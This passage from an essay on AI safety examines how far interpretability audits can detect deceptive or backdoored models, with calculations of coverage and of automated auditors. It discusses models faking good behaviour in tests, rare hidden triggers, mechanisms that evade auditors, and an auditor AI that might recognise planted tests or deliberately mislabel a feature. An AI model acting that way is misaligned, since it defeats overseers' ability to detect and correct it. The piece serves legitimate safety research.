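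Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already argued against relying on interpretability for guarantees in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He accepts that a clever enough model could fake good behaviour in tests, but objects that people who make this point often hold interpretability to a lower standard, although it also has deep problems. He doubts that any current approach can provide high reliability against a superintelligent system, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

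The value of an extra layer of checks depends on whether it misses the same dangerous models as the other layers. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and internal checks independently miss 20%, both miss 4%. If the internal checks instead miss 60% of the dangerous models that pass the behavioural tests, both miss 12%. An auditor could reduce this share without covering much more of the model by choosing internal checks that catch the kinds of dangerous models the behavioural tests are most likely to miss.

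Nanda doesn't appear to have become more hopeful about full understanding since then. In a later *80,000 Hours* podcast interview on the race to read AI minds, he said he couldn't see a realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want. Wiblin, introducing the interview, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Some readers of Nanda's essay would settle for less than a guarantee. One suggests in a comment that if each generation of models helps to align the next, auditors need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That requires far less than a full list of features, but it does require a measure of deception that stays trustworthy as models improve.

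### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse models, thinks the field is giving up too soon. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, which may mislead, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also worries that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell whether it will still work on the next generation of models.

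Gao thinks progress towards full understanding is measurable, because researchers can keep moving to stricter tests. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests they can devise. He sees this as room for improvement, and suggests a fully interpretable GPT-1 as a possible next step. He also says it might not be possible to understand a network completely.

One commenter on his essay argues that even a targeted audit needs complete coverage if its answer must be certain. Someone with plenty of time and only one question about a model would still have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model makes the answer wrong. If a probable answer is enough, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one.

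The pragmatic approach also carries a risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge their work by whether an intervention succeeds, they gradually stop asking whether they understand the model. The Sonnet 4.5 result is a fair test of this argument. The steering clearly worked, because it exposed behaviour the tests had missed, but it gave no indication of what else the tests had missed.

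Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic than either camp. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare the terabytes of weights in an advanced model with the paragraph or so that a person can keep in mind. Compressing a terabyte to a kilobyte means shrinking it by a factor of a billion. This would first remove the odd cases that follow no simple rule, which are often where the risks are. They would rather study large-scale patterns of activity, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules.

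An audit report doesn't have to fit in a paragraph, though. Nobody can keep a whole large computer program in mind, but engineers still find faults by reading the relevant part. The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer has the same weakness, because a direction for "honesty" calculated from example prompts is also a summary and could also fail on unusual cases. Their criticism of the field's record is stronger, since even sympathetic researchers are disappointed by it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that the field has produced useful results, such as better model designs inspired by induction heads. That is a good answer to the claim that interpretability is useless, but better model designs don't make an audit more complete.

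### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive sooner.

An audit that found 60% of a model's problems every time would arguably meet the goal of finding "most" of them, even without a complete list of the model's internal pathways. But auditing experiments so far have not come close to that. In *AuditBench*, tools that used a model's internals barely improved the average success rate.

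On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term effort to understand models fully. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes. One reason is that the problem has become more urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read the text may catch less.

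This looks like a sensible way to pursue Amodei's goal, but it is also a retreat from exhaustive audits. Amodei's tone has also changed. In September 2026 he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his admission that, however long Anthropic's safety reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

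### What 99% coverage is worth

One difficulty Nanda lists is knowing how much of a model an auditor must understand before ruling out deception. Would 90% be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%? The percentage matters less than what is in the part the auditor doesn't understand.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains one dangerous feature. An auditor who would recognise that feature on sight inspects 99% of the model's features and finds nothing.

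| Chance that a dangerous feature would be in the missing 1% | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 1% (the gaps are random) | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

An audit that inspects 99% of a model reduces the risk about ninetyfold if the parts it misses are random, but doesn't reduce it at all if dangerous features are always in those parts.

There are good reasons to expect the required coverage to be nearer the bottom of the table. Dictionaries tend to miss rare features, which could include a trigger for bad behaviour. Retraining a model whenever auditors find something would make this worse, because the mechanisms that survive will tend to be the ones auditors can't see. Another commenter on Gao's essay thinks this limits how useful the pragmatic methods can become, and hopes that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade.

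An auditor can make the gaps in coverage random by picking features to inspect at random from a list, but this leaves out any features not on the list. With Amodei's figures, inspecting all 30 million known features out of a billion would lower the risk only from 10% to 9.7%, even if the known ones were a random sample.

Safety assurance also depends on how reliably the auditor recognises dangerous features. If the auditor recognises 80% of those it examines, examining a random 99% of all features catches 79.2% of the dangerous ones on average. Raising coverage to 99.9% increases that to 79.9%, so the effort would be better spent on improving recognition.

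The coverage needed also depends on how many features a mechanism uses and whether any one of them is enough to reveal it. If a mechanism uses three features and any one would reveal it, an audit with 99% coverage and random gaps has a one-in-a-million chance of missing all three. If the features look harmless individually and the auditor has to see all of them to notice the problem, the same audit would include the full set 90% of the time for a mechanism of ten features, but only 37% of the time for one of 100.

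One reader of Nanda's essay proposes closing the gap by running only the part of a model that auditors understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, the developer could leave out the rest, along with anything hiding in it. This would turn a missing explanation into a loss of performance, which is easy to measure. But another commenter replies that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. Leaving out the unexplained part can also reduce performance a lot, as it did in OpenAI's test on one layer of GPT-4. Even in the part that auditors understand, thousands of rules that each make sense may do something unexpected together.

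### Automated auditors

AI systems can already label features and run investigations, and the supply of this labour grows as AI improves. Olah wrote in 2023 that, since AI seems to be on an exponential trend, interpretability may keep up best by attaching itself to the same trend. At one minute per feature, 10,000 agents could go through a billion features in about ten weeks, which no human team could do.

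Whether the agents can keep pace depends on what they have to check. The table shows how much larger a model they could cover in the same time if their number grew tenfold.

| What the agents check | Growth in the model they can absorb |
|---|---|
| Every feature | 10 times as many features |
| Every pair of features | 3.2 times as many |
| Every triple | 2.2 times as many |
| Every path through components | Less than half of one extra layer |

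The last row uses Llama-3.1-8B, where each extra layer multiplies the number of paths by 194. Labour could not plausibly grow that fast. Automated auditors could keep pace with a list of features, and perhaps with pairs of features, but they would need shortcuts for paths. They could, for example, add up the effects of paths without listing them, or find structure that rules out most of them.

They might well find such shortcuts. Nanda allows for this possibility in his otherwise pessimistic essay. He says he can't predict what would happen if AI quickly did thousands of years' worth of expert research, and he mentions detailed inspection of every feature as one of the strange strategies this would allow. This is probably the best remaining argument for exhaustive audits.

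Someone would still have to check the features the agents flagged. If the agents wrongly flagged one feature in a thousand, they would raise a million false alarms across a billion features. Checking those at ten minutes each would take one person about 83 years of full-time work, so AI would also have to do most of that checking.

So it matters whether the auditing model can be trusted. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a model which puts another model's activations into words may make up the thoughts it reports. Unintentional mistakes like these are fairly easy to measure. A developer could plant 300 known dangerous features among the others, and if the auditor caught them all, the developer could be 95% confident that its miss rate on features of that kind was below about 1%.

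A dishonest auditor is harder to deal with. It might recognise the planted features as a test, or share the faults of the model it is inspecting, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways. Olah thinks there are probably ways around the problem, but expects many of them to make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods, which would remove much of its value as a separate layer of safety. He would prefer a version of interpretability that people can do entirely by themselves. If that isn't possible, he sees a possible middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. People could soon expose a careless auditor by rechecking some labels at random. But if the auditor had deliberately mislabelled a single feature out of a billion, rechecking 10,000 labels would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it.
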